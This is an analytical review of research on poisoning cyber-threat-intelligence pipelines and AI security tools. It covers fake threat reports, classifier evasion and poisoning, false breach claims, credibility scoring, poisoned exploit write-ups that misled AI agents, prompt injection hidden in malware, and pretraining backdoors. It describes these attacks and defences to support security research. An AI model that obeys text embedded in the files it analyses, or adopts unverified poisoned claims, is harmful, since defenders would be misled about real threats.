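In *Generating Fake Cyber Threat Intelligence Using Transformer-Based Models* (2021), Ranade, Piplai and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on security news, vulnerability records and reports about hacking groups. They then gave it the first sentence of a real text and had it generate the rest. One generated text placed APT41, a Chinese state-backed group, in Moscow.

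Ten security professionals, with 15 years of experience on average, each judged 56 texts, half of them real and half generated. They accepted the fakes as true in 220 of 280 judgements (79%) and the real texts in 206 of 280 (74%). Overall, they were right in 266 of 560 judgements (47.5%), slightly worse than guessing. The researchers also give an accuracy of 36.8%, which does not match their own counts. Ranade repeated that figure in The CyberWire's *Misinformation risk and the security community* (2021).

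The participants called about three quarters of all the texts true, so they seem to have believed most of what they read. They were not allowed to look anything up, whereas an analyst at work could have found out in a minute which country APT41 comes from. The test therefore shows that experts could not recognise a false report by reading alone, but it does not show that they would have acted on one.

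The fakes that the professionals caught contained more language errors than the ones they missed, and Ranade and colleagues proposed software to look for such errors as one defence. Current models make far fewer of these errors than GPT-2 did, so that defence is now less effective.

The researchers also tested how false text affected a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between named things, such as a hacking campaign and the techniques it used. Their software read reports and added the links automatically. They gave it a false text about the SolarWinds hack, in which attackers reached many organisations through a network-monitoring company. The software added two meaningless "techniques" to the campaign, so a query for its techniques returned four answers, two of them false.

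The researchers fed the text to their own system and did not measure whether any security product using the graph would have performed worse. The damage would also be fairly easy to repair if the graph recorded which report each link came from, because someone could delete every link from the false report.

### Filters that check the topic

Before a post reaches a knowledge graph or an analyst, a filter often has to separate it from a mass of posts that have nothing to do with security. Shafee, Bessani and Ferreira (2025), in *False Alarms, Real Damage*, a study they revised in January 2026, examined three ways to attack such a system:

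- In evasion, the attacker writes text that a trained filter misjudges.
- In flooding, the attacker gets so much text through that analysts struggle to find the real warnings.
- In poisoning, text that got through enters the data for the next round of training and makes the filter worse.

They tested all three on a classifier that recognises security-related tweets. Most of the work concerned evasion, because their fakes had to get past the classifier before they could have any other effect.

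For the evasion test, GPT-4o wrote texts that sounded like security warnings but had no security content. Three professionals removed the unconvincing ones, which left 9,734. The specialised classifier accepted 97% of these as security-related. When the researchers used general language models as filters instead, GPT-4o accepted 75%, even though it had written the texts, and GPT-5-mini accepted 68%. Texts based on longer passages from threat reports gave similar results.

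The 97% is partly a result of the method, because the researchers had revised their instructions to GPT-4o until more than 80% of the texts fooled the same classifier. But even the texts produced with their first instructions fooled the classifier 87% of the time and fooled GPT-4o 51% of the time.

These figures measure whether a text looks like security news, not whether it is true. Even a perfect filter of this kind would accept a false report about a real hacking group, because the report is still a security text. The evasion test therefore provides little evidence of how well software can recognise false reports.

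The flooding test has a similar limitation. The classifier accepted 88% of 110,740 reworded copies of genuine security tweets, but the copies really were about security, so accepting them was mostly correct. A flood of them might still overwhelm the people reading the results, though the researchers did not test that.

Shafee and colleagues tested poisoning by adding 9,402 fakes labelled as security-related to the classifier's training data over seven rounds. The classifier's F1 score was 0.93 after the first 500 fakes, 0.90 after 4,500 and 0.57 after all of them. By the end, fakes made up nearly half of the training texts labelled as security-related. By contrast, many of the backdoor attacks on malware detectors needed to poison only 1% of the training data or less, and they hardly changed the overall score. A developer who tested this classifier after each round would see the problem long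 before the last round.

The simulation also assumes that analysts, who must confirm alerts before the system learns from them, would confirm the fake ones. The three professionals who approved the texts knew they were fake and judged only whether they resembled security text. Shafee and colleagues counted this approval as the analysts' confirmation and acknowledge that it could have introduced bias. An analyst who investigated one of these alerts would probably find no threat.

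### False breach claims

Shafee and colleagues write that confirmed poisoning of threat-intelligence platforms is "rarely disclosed publicly". They cite a *FOR589 Blog* post by Thomas for related cases of deception, but it mainly describes criminals who got into such platforms to steal from them. None of these criminals planted a false threat report. One, for example, impersonated a chief executive to join InfraGard, an FBI information-sharing network, and copied its members' details.

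False breach claims are the closest real examples that Shafee and colleagues offer. In January 2024, a user of a hacking forum claimed to have data on nearly 50 million customers of the car rental company Europcar and, according to Cyber Daily, posted 31 customers' records as proof. Europcar replied that the data was fake. PC Gamer's *No honour among thieves as ChatGPT used to create fake leak* reports that the addresses did not exist and that none of the email addresses were in the company's database. HackManac had listed the claim in its repository of known attacks, then marked the entry false and removed it. Europcar thought ChatGPT had probably invented the customers, but ITPro's *Nearly 50 million Europcar customer records put up for sale* reports that experts disagreed about whether AI was responsible.

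A larger case followed two years later. GuidePoint Security's *GRITREP* (2026) describes a ransomware group called 0APT, which appeared in late January 2026 and named more than 200 victims within about a week. Some of these victims were companies that did not exist, and the group had not broken into the rest. GuidePoint suspects 0APT wanted to frighten companies into paying or to cheat other criminals, whom it charged one bitcoin to join.

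Security researchers soon noticed the invented names, but after more than a week some threat-intelligence sources were still describing 0APT as a sophisticated new group. GuidePoint Security thinks the cause may have been unchecked AI-generated content or poor quality control. In April a rival gang broke into 0APT's servers and published the logs. According to Halcyon's *0APT vs KryBit* (2026), the logs confirmed that 0APT had made up all of its original victims, more than 190 by Halcyon's count.

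The sources that took 0APT seriously were partly right. Cynthia Kaiser of Halcyon told CyberScoop that the group was probably bluffing about its victims but that its ransomware worked. A report on 0APT could therefore be right about the malware and wrong about the victims, and a single credibility score for the whole report would not distinguish between the two claims.

Nobody has reported an AI model that trained on or retrieved the claims in either case, and the people behind them were apparently after money or attention. But the cases show that a fabricated story can enter the services defenders rely on, and 0APT's stayed there after others had exposed it.

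### Scoring documents by their links

An AI assistant may retrieve reports that contradict each other. One option is to let the language model decide which to trust. Meng, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence*, had 15 models score the reliability of sources. They measured performance by AUC, which here is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen reliable source above a randomly chosen unreliable one. Guessing gives 0.5. GPT-5 reached 0.912, but the seven models specialised for cybersecurity reached only 0.537 to 0.738.

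Conflicting reports also caused many of the models' failures on wider threat-intelligence tasks. Meng and colleagues found such conflicts in about 25% of cases for general models and 19% for the cybersecurity models. These conflicts were ordinary ones in threat data, and an attacker could create worse ones on purpose. Newer models may handle them better.

In *RAGRank*, Jia, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) score each document by its origin and its support from other documents. They argue against relying on what a document says because information about a new attack is often impossible to check at first, and a skilled attacker can imitate the style of a genuine report. They later renamed their method from RAGRank to AuthRank.

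AuthRank builds on PageRank, the method Google used to rank web pages. A page scores highly in PageRank if other high-scoring pages link to it. Threat reports often contain no links, so Jia and colleagues use a language model to infer them. The model compares pairs of similar documents and rates from 0 to 1 how far the newer one continues the older one. The rating becomes the weight of a link from the newer document to the older. The researchers also describe versions that use explicit citations or links between individual claims, but they report results only for inferred links.

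The link score α of a document *i* is

$$\alpha(d_i) = \frac{1-\beta}{n} + \beta \sum_{j} \frac{w_{ji}}{\sum_{k} w_{jk}}\,\alpha(d_j)$$

where *n* is the number of documents, *w* with the subscript *ji* is the weight of the link from document *j* to document *i*, and β is 0.85. Every document gets the same small base score. It also receives a share of the score of each document that links to it.

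Suppose a collection holds four documents. A is a security company's report from 30 months ago, and B is a recent news article that follows up on A. C is a new report by the company that wrote A, with a link of weight 0.6 to A and one of weight 0.2 to B. P is an attacker's post, which has no links.

The base score is 0.15 divided by 4, or 0.0375. Nothing links to C or P, so they keep that score. C's link to B has a weight of 0.2, a quarter of C's total link weight, so B receives a quarter of C's score, multiplied by 0.85. B's score is therefore 0.0375 + 0.85 × 0.25 × 0.0375 = 0.0455. A receives all of B's score and three quarters of C's, also multiplied by 0.85, which added to the base score makes 0.1001.

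AuthRank then reduces a document's score by a fixed percentage for each month past a chosen age, so that old reports do not dominate. At 1% a month after the first year, A loses 18%. AuthRank also adds the author's credibility, which is the average score of that author's documents. This helps a new report from an established author. Finally, it rescales the totals so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1.

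| Document | Link score | After time decay | Author credibility | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, company's old report | 0.1001 | 0.0820 | 0.0598 | 1.00 |
| B, news article | 0.0455 | 0.0455 | 0.0455 | 0.24 |
| C, company's new report | 0.0375 | 0.0375 | 0.0598 | 0.33 |
| P, attacker's post | 0.0375 | 0.0375 | 0.0375 | 0.00 |

If the assistant needs two documents, it first retrieves the four most similar to the question and then keeps the two with the highest scores. Here it keeps A and C, even if P matches the question best. Jia and colleagues chose two steps because a single combined score could let a famous document displace a more relevant one.

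The researchers say they average the credibility of a report's co-authors, but their formula adds the scores together, which would favour reports with many authors.

### How well the scores worked

The main test used MS MARCO, a standard set of questions and documents that is not about security. Jia and colleagues used poisoned versions made by other researchers, with one to five false documents per question. Adding the credibility scores improved the language model's accuracy by about 10–15% in most cases. The dataset has no dates or authors, so this tested only the links. Jia and colleagues also told the model to prefer documents with high scores, so the gain may not come from the re-ranking alone.

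They then built a collection of about 300 excerpts from threat reports, news and Wikipedia. They asked five questions about four well-known hacking groups and planted ten false texts for each question. The model answered four of the five questions correctly. For the question about the affiliation of Cozy Bear, a Russian group, the planted texts named China. The highest score among them was 0.31, while the Wikipedia article scored 0.92, and the model gave Wikipedia's answer.

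The fifth question was about the purpose of Scattered Spider, a cybercriminal group. The search retrieved only planted texts, which scored 0.22 at most, and the model declined to answer. Declining is better than repeating the false claim, but re-ranking cannot recover a true document that the first search missed.

Five questions are too few for a reliable success rate. Jia and colleagues also do not report how the model answered them without the scores. The groups are famous, so a language model may well have learned from its training data that Cozy Bear is Russian.

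Another test was closer to what an attacker might want. The researchers wrote a blog post, attributed to an invented security company, that declared a web domain harmless before an imaginary attacker used it. Without credibility scores, the model relied on the post and called the domain benign. With the scores, a different document ranked first, and the model replied that it did not know because it had no reliable information. That answer would give an analyst a reason to investigate.

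### New threats and patient attackers

The same caution could suppress a true warning. If an unknown researcher had written C in the example with four documents, its final score would be 0, the same as the attacker's post, because nothing links to either and neither author has a record. The first report of a new attack will often be in this position. Time decay does not help much, since it lowers the scores of old documents without giving a new one any support. Jia and colleagues tested a false early report but not a true one, so the number of true warnings the scoring would suppress is unknown.

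A system that ignored unknown authors might have to wait for a better-known source to repeat an early warning, and the delay could be considerable. Shafee and colleagues cite earlier work that found security-related tweets up to 148 days before the US vulnerability database disclosed the flaws.

Jia and colleagues also assume an attacker who tries only to match the question and ignores the score. They leave attacks on the score for future work and expect some to resemble the ways people have manipulated PageRank. The inferred links are one weak point, since the language model sometimes linked genuine documents to malicious ones, largely because the malicious ones also contained true facts.

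Jia and colleagues describe how an attacker could also exploit reputation by publishing accurate information for a long time and then one false report. The attacker's credibility would raise the false report's score on the day it appeared. They do not yet know how much accurate work this would take, but language models have made it easier to produce. *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), a study of how people perceive AI-generated disinformation, found that participants correctly identified the origin of truthful AI-written text only 44.6% of the time, compared with 58.6% for false AI-written text. The study suggests that truthful text could build a source's credibility before later fabrications.

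An attacker may not need a reputation if established sources repeat the false claim. While some threat-intelligence services were promoting 0APT, AuthRank would probably have scored their reports highly, because the writers had a track record and later reports continued earlier ones. It could have counted this repetition as support, just as defenders can mistake copied indicators for independent confirmation.

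Later corrections would not have directly raised or lowered those scores, because a report should create no link to an older one that it contradicts. An earlier method, ClaimTrust, allowed negative links, but Jia and colleagues rejected them because an attacker could use them to lower the scores of legitimate documents.

Shafee and colleagues suggest checking a report's content as well as its source, for example by comparing it with databases of known vulnerabilities and attack techniques. This could catch a false statement about APT41, but it would help little with a web domain that nobody has described before. They also expect organisations to tolerate different amounts of uncertainty. A national security team may want unverified posts from criminal forums, while a bank or hospital will usually prefer to wait for confirmation.

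## Poisoned write-ups read by AI security agents

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a command line or a web browser, so that it can carry out a task in several steps. Security teams have begun to use agents to investigate incidents and to check whether attackers could exploit a flaw in their software. These agents often start by retrieving write-ups, in which people explain how they exploited a particular flaw. Strangers post many of these on blogs and code-sharing sites, sometimes within hours of a flaw becoming public. A false write-up could lead an agent to report that a dangerous flaw is harmless.

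In *Poisoned Playbooks*, Park, Choi and Nam (2026) tested this on an agent they had assembled, using a private collection of documents. They did not test a commercial product or publish any of the false write-ups for other people's agents to find.

### One false write-up per task

The agent could search 8,651 security write-ups by keyword and by similarity of meaning. Its tasks were 11 challenges from Dreamhack, a training site where players exploit deliberately flawed programs, and 11 real vulnerabilities. For each task, the researchers wrote one false write-up, which took 30 to 60 minutes. It looked like an ordinary solution but made a false claim about the software. For the real vulnerabilities, these claims concerned protective mechanisms, such as a check that supposedly blocked the attack. The write-ups contained no instructions for the model and did not change its parameters.

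In some tests the researchers gave the agent the false write-up directly, and in others they added it to the collection and let the agent search. When the attack succeeded in the search tests, the false write-up ranked at or near the top of the results. The agent often retrieved the write-up even when the attack failed, but rejected its claim.

The study measures the poison adoption rate, based on a yes-or-no judgement of whether the agent's strategy depended on a claim found only in the false write-up. An agent that mentioned the claim and then ignored it would not count as adopting it. Park and colleagues do not state how many times they ran each case, so a rate of 100% for one vulnerability could come from a single run.

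Most of the work used two versions of Anthropic's Claude, Opus 4 and the newer Opus 4.6. The researchers also compared Claude with OpenAI's GPT-5.3 and Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro on nine of the challenges, in conditions where there was no correct write-up to compete with the false one. GPT-5.3 and Gemini adopted the false claim in all nine, and Claude did so in all five for which the study gives a result. In four of the nine challenges, the false claim led the agent to dismiss a real flaw. In three, the agent pursued a route that could not work, and in the other two it found the right kind of flaw but tried to exploit it incorrectly.

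### What an agent can check

The agents did reject some false claims, even when the researchers gave them the write-up directly. According to Park and colleagues, whether an agent rejects a claim depends on what evidence it has to refute the claim, and they sort claims into three levels on this basis. Suppose an agent is examining an online shop and can read the shop's source code.

- A *code-verifiable* claim is one that this material can settle. If a write-up states that the login page removes dangerous characters, the agent can read the code for the login page and see that it does not.
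- A *knowledge-verifiable* claim goes beyond the material, but the model may have learned enough in training to judge it. A false statement about how a popular programming language handles text would be an example. Newer models may reject claims of this kind that older ones accept.
- A *runtime-dependent* claim concerns something like how one version of a database treats a rare request while it is running. Neither the code at hand nor the model's training settles it.

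If *c* is the claim, *S* the material available to the agent and *K* the model's own knowledge, the level *L* is

$$L(c; S, K) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } S \text{ can settle } c \\ 2 & \text{if } S \text{ cannot settle } c \text{, but } K \text{ is enough to judge it} \\ 3 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The level therefore depends on the agent as well as the claim. A runtime-dependent claim can become code-verifiable if the agent gets more source code, or knowledge-verifiable if the agent uses a newer model that has learned more about the software.

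### Old and new vulnerabilities

The tests on real vulnerabilities used Claude Opus 4.6. It always rejected the false claims about the three well-documented vulnerabilities: one in the automation server Jenkins, Log4Shell in the logging library Log4j, and Spring4Shell in the programming framework Spring.

The other eight vulnerabilities became public after the model's training data ended. For seven of them, including flaws in Microsoft SharePoint, the encryption library OpenSSL and the web framework React, the adoption rate was 100%. An earlier model had adopted the false claim about the eighth, a flaw in the database Redis, but Opus 4.6 rejected it, citing details of how Redis isolates the scripts it runs. Severity does not explain the pattern, because nearly all 11 vulnerabilities scored at least 9.8 out of 10.

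The 100% rate for runtime-dependent claims is weaker support for the three levels than it looks. Park and colleagues assigned levels to the real vulnerabilities partly by whether the agent had adopted the claim. The Redis claim counts as knowledge-verifiable because the newer model rejected it. If that model had rejected any of the other seven, that claim would presumably have changed level too, and the rate would still be 100%.

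One challenge, built on a false claim about the database SQLite, also fits the study's categories poorly. The study lists it as runtime-dependent, which means the available code should not be able to settle the claim. Models from all three companies adopted the claim in the comparison between models, but in the full test the agent rejected the claim after finding code that contradicted it.

A simpler explanation is that the model had learned a lot about the old vulnerabilities and nothing about the new ones. At least one false claim it rejected, about how Java restricts a risky kind of lookup, also concerned runtime behaviour. This would still be a serious problem, because people most need outside information when a vulnerability is new.

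### Whether a working agent would be fooled

The conditions favoured the attacker, because in the full tests Park and colleagues withheld correct write-ups where necessary so that nothing competed with the false one. They chose Dreamhack partly because most of the material about its challenges is in Korean, which leaves few competing sources in English. They report that adoption of the false write-up fell when there was some competition but did not disappear. The setup is more realistic for new vulnerabilities than for old ones, since a collection of documents might contain no correct write-ups of a flaw that became public yesterday but would contain plenty about a famous one.

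The agents also made little effort to check the write-ups' claims. None of them looked up the exact version of the software or tested how it behaved while running. A human tester with access to the target would often try the attack. The source code for React, OpenSSL and the document-processing tool Apache Tika is public, so an agent with internet access could look for the protection that the write-up described. Microsoft does not publish SharePoint's source code, so an agent would probably need a running copy. Park and colleagues accept that agents with better ways to check might handle some of these claims.

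The agent played the attacker in every task. A defender's agent that assesses new vulnerabilities would do similar work, and a false write-up could lead it to conclude that a patch can wait. But the study did not test an agent that sorts alerts, which relies more on the organisation's own logs.

All three companies have released stronger models since, and nobody appears to have rerun the tests on them. Opus 4.6 already rejected some claims that Opus 4 had adopted. As Park and colleagues argue, better reasoning cannot supply evidence the agent does not have, but a more capable agent may be more likely to get that evidence.

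*Oracle Poisoning* (Kereopa-Yorke, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest independent evidence. It studied a database of 42 million entries describing an organisation's software, which AI agents query to answer questions about the code. In the main experiment, a search tool returned false entries about a safety check that did not exist. The researchers then asked nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google whether the code was protected against a common attack. In all 269 completed trials, the model accepted that it was, although some answers from one Claude model included caveats.

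Acceptance fell to 3%, 7% and 55% when the researchers instead asked three of the models for a general review of the code's security. GPT-5.1 never accepted the false data when it was included as text in the question, but always accepted it when it came from a tool. Tests that put a document directly in the question may therefore underestimate the danger for some models.

Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues also planted obviously insecure code, presented as established practice. The models accepted it in only 0% to 20% of trials, which fits the idea that models resist falsehoods that conflict with their training. However, the attacker in this study needs write access to the organisation's database, which is much harder to get than an account on a public blog.

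### Telling the agent to check

Park and colleagues tested a simple defence called verification prompting, which instructs the agent to separate the claims it can check against the available material from those it cannot. In tests on five challenges, this cut the adoption rate from 100% to 0% on four and to about 0% on the fifth. The agent marked the false claims as unverified and went back to working from the source code.

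It could do so because the challenges came with source code. If an agent has only a short description of a new vulnerability and one write-up, the same instruction may make it more cautious but will not give it the right answer. The published results also do not show how often the instruction made the agent set aside true write-ups. This could happen often, since an agent that cannot check a claim has no direct way to tell whether it is true.

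Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues did measure this kind of drawback. When asked to consider whether a particular entry was forged, the three models they tested caught the forgery in 97% to 100% of trials with a real tool. But a defender who already knows which entry to suspect has little need for this help. A general challenge that did not point to the forgery made the models doubt sound data as often as false data, so the researchers judged it useless. Adding warnings to the system's standing instructions had no effect. The two studies used different instructions, so their results do not contradict each other, but five successful cases are weak evidence for relying on a prompt.

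Comparing sources worked better. When the models in the database study could check the entries against other tools, acceptance fell from 100% to between 0% and 25%. Park and colleagues similarly found that retrieving several write-ups substantially reduced adoption of a false one when a correct one existed, although they give no figures. Comparison did not help when the false write-up was the only one on the subject, and credibility scores such as AuthRank's have the same limit. Park and colleagues also expect that an attacker could publish several false write-ups that agree with one another, but they did not test this.

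The surest defence in the database study was to stop agents and their users from writing to the database, but nobody can restrict who publishes write-ups. Park and colleagues recommend that an agent treat any plan that depends on a single unverifiable claim as provisional, and look for more evidence or ask a person before acting on it.

### Fresh information or trusted sources

An organisation could restrict its agent to well-established sources. The agent would lose little useful information about Log4Shell, because people have been writing about it since 2021. But the restriction would make the agent much less useful for a new vulnerability, where its value comes largely from reading what somebody published that morning.

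Fresh sources can be unreliable even when nobody has deliberately poisoned them, as happened with React2Shell, one of the seven vulnerabilities on which the attack succeeded. The vulnerability became public on 3 December 2025. Baines describes the first wave of published exploits in *React2Shell Exploits on GitHub* as almost entirely useless AI-generated code. Someone released a working exploit the next afternoon, and better ones followed. Baines works for VulnCheck, which reviews public exploits by hand. By noon on 10 December, its staff had approved 128 and blocked 127.

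Popularity, measured by GitHub stars (the site's equivalent of likes), was a poor guide to quality. Of the 128 approved exploits, 72 had no stars and 21 had only one, so a filter requiring at least two stars would have removed 93 of them.

In July 2025, *The PoC Pollution Problem* (h0wdy and hrbrmstr, 2025) warned that broken, AI-generated exploits were wasting the time of people who write detection rules and creating dangerous blind spots. An AI agent could be misled too if it ran a broken exploit, saw it fail and concluded that the software was safe.

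Checking sources by hand takes a lot of work, but it can be quick. VulnCheck's reviewed collection includes React2Shell exploits with an entry date of 4 December, the day after disclosure. An agent limited to that collection would have missed only the first day, when little useful material was available. But its owner would depend on one company's reviewers, who may take longer with other vulnerabilities, since few attract as much attention as React2Shell.

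### Text for AI analysts inside malware

Attackers can also put text meant for a language model into the malware itself. Many analysis tools now extract the text from a suspicious file and give it to a model along with the analyst's question. If some of that text imitates an instruction, the model may follow it, which is called prompt injection. A poisoned write-up instead supplies false facts and can affect every agent that retrieves it. Text inside a malicious file normally affects only the analysis of that file, so it is closer to evasion than to poisoning, unless somebody stores the wrong verdict as a training label.

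Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes the first publicly reported case, a crude prototype uploaded to VirusTotal in June 2025. It contained a prompt for the model to ignore its instructions and report that it had found no malware, but the two OpenAI models that Check Point tested did not follow the prompt.

State-aligned groups have since tried it. In June 2026, SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* described a Mac backdoor that the company links to North Korea. The backdoor contains 38 fake system messages meant to make an AI tool abandon its analysis, but SentinelLABS does not report that they worked. In September 2026, ESET's *GuardBreaker* described a script that UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group, had used against a target in Ukraine. The script included a request that AI models normally refuse, apparently so that a scanner would stop before it reached the malicious code. The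 request is good evidence of the group's intent, but it does not show that any scanner stopped.

In *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, Fetterman (2026) of Cisco Talos examined 84 samples from four malware families, collected between January 2025 and July 2026. The best techniques steered the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs. This does not show how often a deployed product gave a wrong verdict. But adding text meant to mislead an AI takes almost no effort, so even a modest success rate may be worthwhile to an attacker. Malware authors also copy one another. For example, a comment that falsely described one script as harmless reappeared word for word in nine others, from at least four sources.

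The text has to be readable for a model to act on it, so defenders can search for it. Fetterman advises defenders to keep using AI in their analysis but to treat everything inside a sample as evidence, never as an instruction. Cisco Talos now looks for such text to find new malware.

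## Language models trained on security data

The effect of a poisoned write-up is harder to undo once a developer has trained a model on it, because deleting the text doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Nobody has publicly reported a deployed security model that an outsider poisoned this way. The evidence comes from one small experiment with security alerts, larger experiments with general language models, and what developers of security models disclose about their data.

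### Alerts from a user called Alice

Security teams receive more alerts than they can investigate, and some use a language model to sort them. In *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025) tested whether fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples, could make such a model dismiss malicious alerts from one user. They tested two small open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Alibaba's Qwen3 with 4 billion. They wrote 1,000 simple alerts about suspicious programs, 850 of them benign. For the poisoned version, they added 100 malicious alerts from a user called Alice, all labelled benign.

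| Model | Training | Accuracy on validation alerts | Alice's malicious alerts passed as benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | None | 18.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 | Clean | 96% | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 | Poisoned | 82.7% | 100% |
| Qwen3 | None | 17.3% | 0% |
| Qwen3 | Clean | 86% | 71% |
| Qwen3 | Poisoned | 82.7% | 100% |

Both poisoned models missed every malicious alert from Alice. But Qwen3 already missed 71% of them when trained on clean data, so the poison accounts for less than a third of its failures.

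Karlsen and Eilertsen argue that a poisoned model could look like an improvement. They imagine a team that switches to a fine-tuned version of its model because it scores better on a benchmark. The poisoned models scored more than four times as high as the untuned ones, but the untuned ones performed very poorly on this task. Calling every alert benign would have been right about 85% of the time. A team that compared the poisoned Llama with a cleanly trained one would have found the poisoned model 13 percentage points less accurate.

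The scores also cast doubt on whether the models learned anything specific to Alice. The untuned Qwen3 scored 17.3% and both poisoned models scored 82.7%. These two figures add up to exactly 100%, as they would if the untuned model called every alert malicious and the poisoned models called every alert benign. Karlsen and Eilertsen do not report how the poisoned models handled other users' malicious alerts, so the models may have a blind spot for Alice or may never raise an alarm at all, which a security team would notice much sooner.

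The researchers also set the labels themselves and did not test a public feed. Their experiment best represents an attack by a dishonest publisher of fine-tuned models or by an insider. An outsider could trigger alerts in Alice's name, but would have to get the organisation's analysts to repeatedly mark them as benign.

### A fixed number of documents

Outsiders can more easily poison the data used in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns from a huge collection of mostly public web text. Earlier studies assumed that an attacker had to control a certain share of this text, which would make large models very hard to poison. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that an attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the text.

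Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. The backdoor was meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at all four model sizes with 250.

Larger models usually train on more text, and the standard amount in this study was about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. If an attacker supplies *N* documents with an average of *L* tokens each, and the model has *P* parameters, the poisoned share *s* of the training text is

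$$s = \frac{N L}{20 P}$$

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens whatever the size of the model.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.00105% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

If the attacker had needed to keep the share at 0.0035%, the largest model would have required about 5,400 documents.

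Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama 3.1 to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, and increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed how many poisoned ones the attack needed. For these language models, at least, the number of poisoned items matters more than their share, a question that the experiments on malware detectors left open.

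### From gibberish to security judgements

The figure of 250 documents may not apply to security judgements, because it is unusually easy to teach a model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The phrase appears almost nowhere else, so no clean document contradicts the poisoned ones. If an attacker wanted a model to say that a famous Russian hacking group is Chinese, the false pages would have to compete with the thousands of accurate pages about the group that the training text probably contains. A false claim about a web domain that nobody else has described would face less competition. Souly and colleagues did not test either kind of claim.

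They also left open whether more complicated behaviours need more documents and whether a backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a side experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's output from English to German.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried to implant a harder behaviour, which was to make a command-line agent issue an attacker's command when a trigger was present. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on partly poisoned web text, then turned them into agents using only clean data.

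With 250 documents, the attack failed completely in all five runs, across all three model sizes. With 2,500, the best result in the main test came from one run of the largest model, which issued the command for 1.4% of prompts when given 32 attempts at each. Each document was only about 200 tokens long, so 2,500 of them held roughly as much text as Souly's 250. The harder behaviour therefore seems to need much more poison, although most of these runs were not repeated and the results were noisy.

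When the poison made up 0.1% of the training text, or about half a million documents, the attack worked much better. With the more effective of two triggers, the largest agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of prompts, and in about half of all attempts. The other trigger worked for only 10.5% of prompts. The backdoor survived all clean training, and the attack succeeded more often on larger models. Hu and colleagues expect models much larger than theirs to be at least as vulnerable, but lacked the resources to test this.

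Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, tested whether poisoning could shift a model's preference between rival companies, which is closer to a judgement. They poisoned models with short texts that favoured one company over its rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, and measured how often the models preferred the favoured company's name in new sentences. Their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, did so 52.5% of the time without poison, 63.7% with poison in 0.001% of the training text, and 71.5% with poison in 0.1%.

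Most of this effect disappeared after instruction tuning on clean examples. The largest model's preference was then only two to three percentage points higher than an unpoisoned model's. Smaller models kept more of the preference, the opposite of what Hu and colleagues found for their backdoor. Clean training may correct a general preference more easily than a response to a trigger that the clean examples never contain. But the two studies also used different models and training data, so this explanation is uncertain.

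A false security judgement could resemble a general preference, such as "this vendor's products are safe", or something closer to a backdoor, such as "ignore alerts that mention this name". None of the three pretraining studies tested whether a poisoned model would misjudge a threat.

### What the builders disclose

Most security language models are general models trained further on security text, much of it from the open web.

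Cisco trained Llama 3.1 on security data to make Foundation-Sec-8B. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report* (Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues, 2025) describes a crawler that started from security websites and followed links from pages that passed a relevance check. It gathered more than 4 tebibytes of raw data, which cleaning reduced to 5.1 billion tokens. The final relevance filter was a small model trained on 26,000 documents that Google's Gemini had labelled as related or unrelated to cybersecurity.

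The team also tried standard rules for removing low-quality text, but dropped most of them because they removed useful pages, including entries from the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Such rules often filter out security writing because it is full of code and abbreviations. Dropping them was reasonable, but it left relevance as the main test, which a false report can pass. The team's report does not list the websites or describe any check for deliberately false content. Cisco was already piloting the model to summarise alerts and draft incident reports.

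Trend Micro discloses more about Primus, its collection of training data for security models. The paper *Primus* (Yu, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) gives document counts for each type of source in a curated part of 191 million tokens. Most of the documents are vulnerability records. Others contain intelligence that Trend Micro's experts compiled partly from underground forums and honeypots, which are decoy computers that record attacks. Some of this information originates with criminals, even though experts handle it before it reaches the model. A larger part, of 2.57 billion tokens, comes from FineWeb, a public collection of cleaned web pages. A classifier selected these pages by topic, with the cut-off set so that most of them would be about security.

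Yu and colleagues removed near-duplicates from the curated part, along with text to which a simple language model assigned a low probability. The probability filter would probably catch gibberish but miss false claims in fluent prose. Removing duplicates would hinder an attacker who posted one text many times, but it could miss reworded versions. Yu and colleagues also tested a finished model with Garak, a tool that probes for weaknesses such as misinformation and prompt injection, and found no significant difference from the original Llama. Like other general tests, Garak would probably miss a backdoor. They do not describe a check for poisoning.

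In *RedSage*, Suryanto, Naseer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 11.7 billion tokens from FineWeb, but acknowledge that the reliability of such text "is not assured". They therefore added 28,637 selected documents, including hacking tutorials and write-ups of security tests, the same kind of text that misled AI agents that retrieved it. A language model turned these documents into 266,180 practice conversations, or about nine per document.

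This step could multiply a false claim. When Graf and colleagues had a language model rewrite poisoned text, it removed nonsense but kept about two thirds of the false claims. Suryanto and colleagues acknowledge that inaccuracies may get through their screening.

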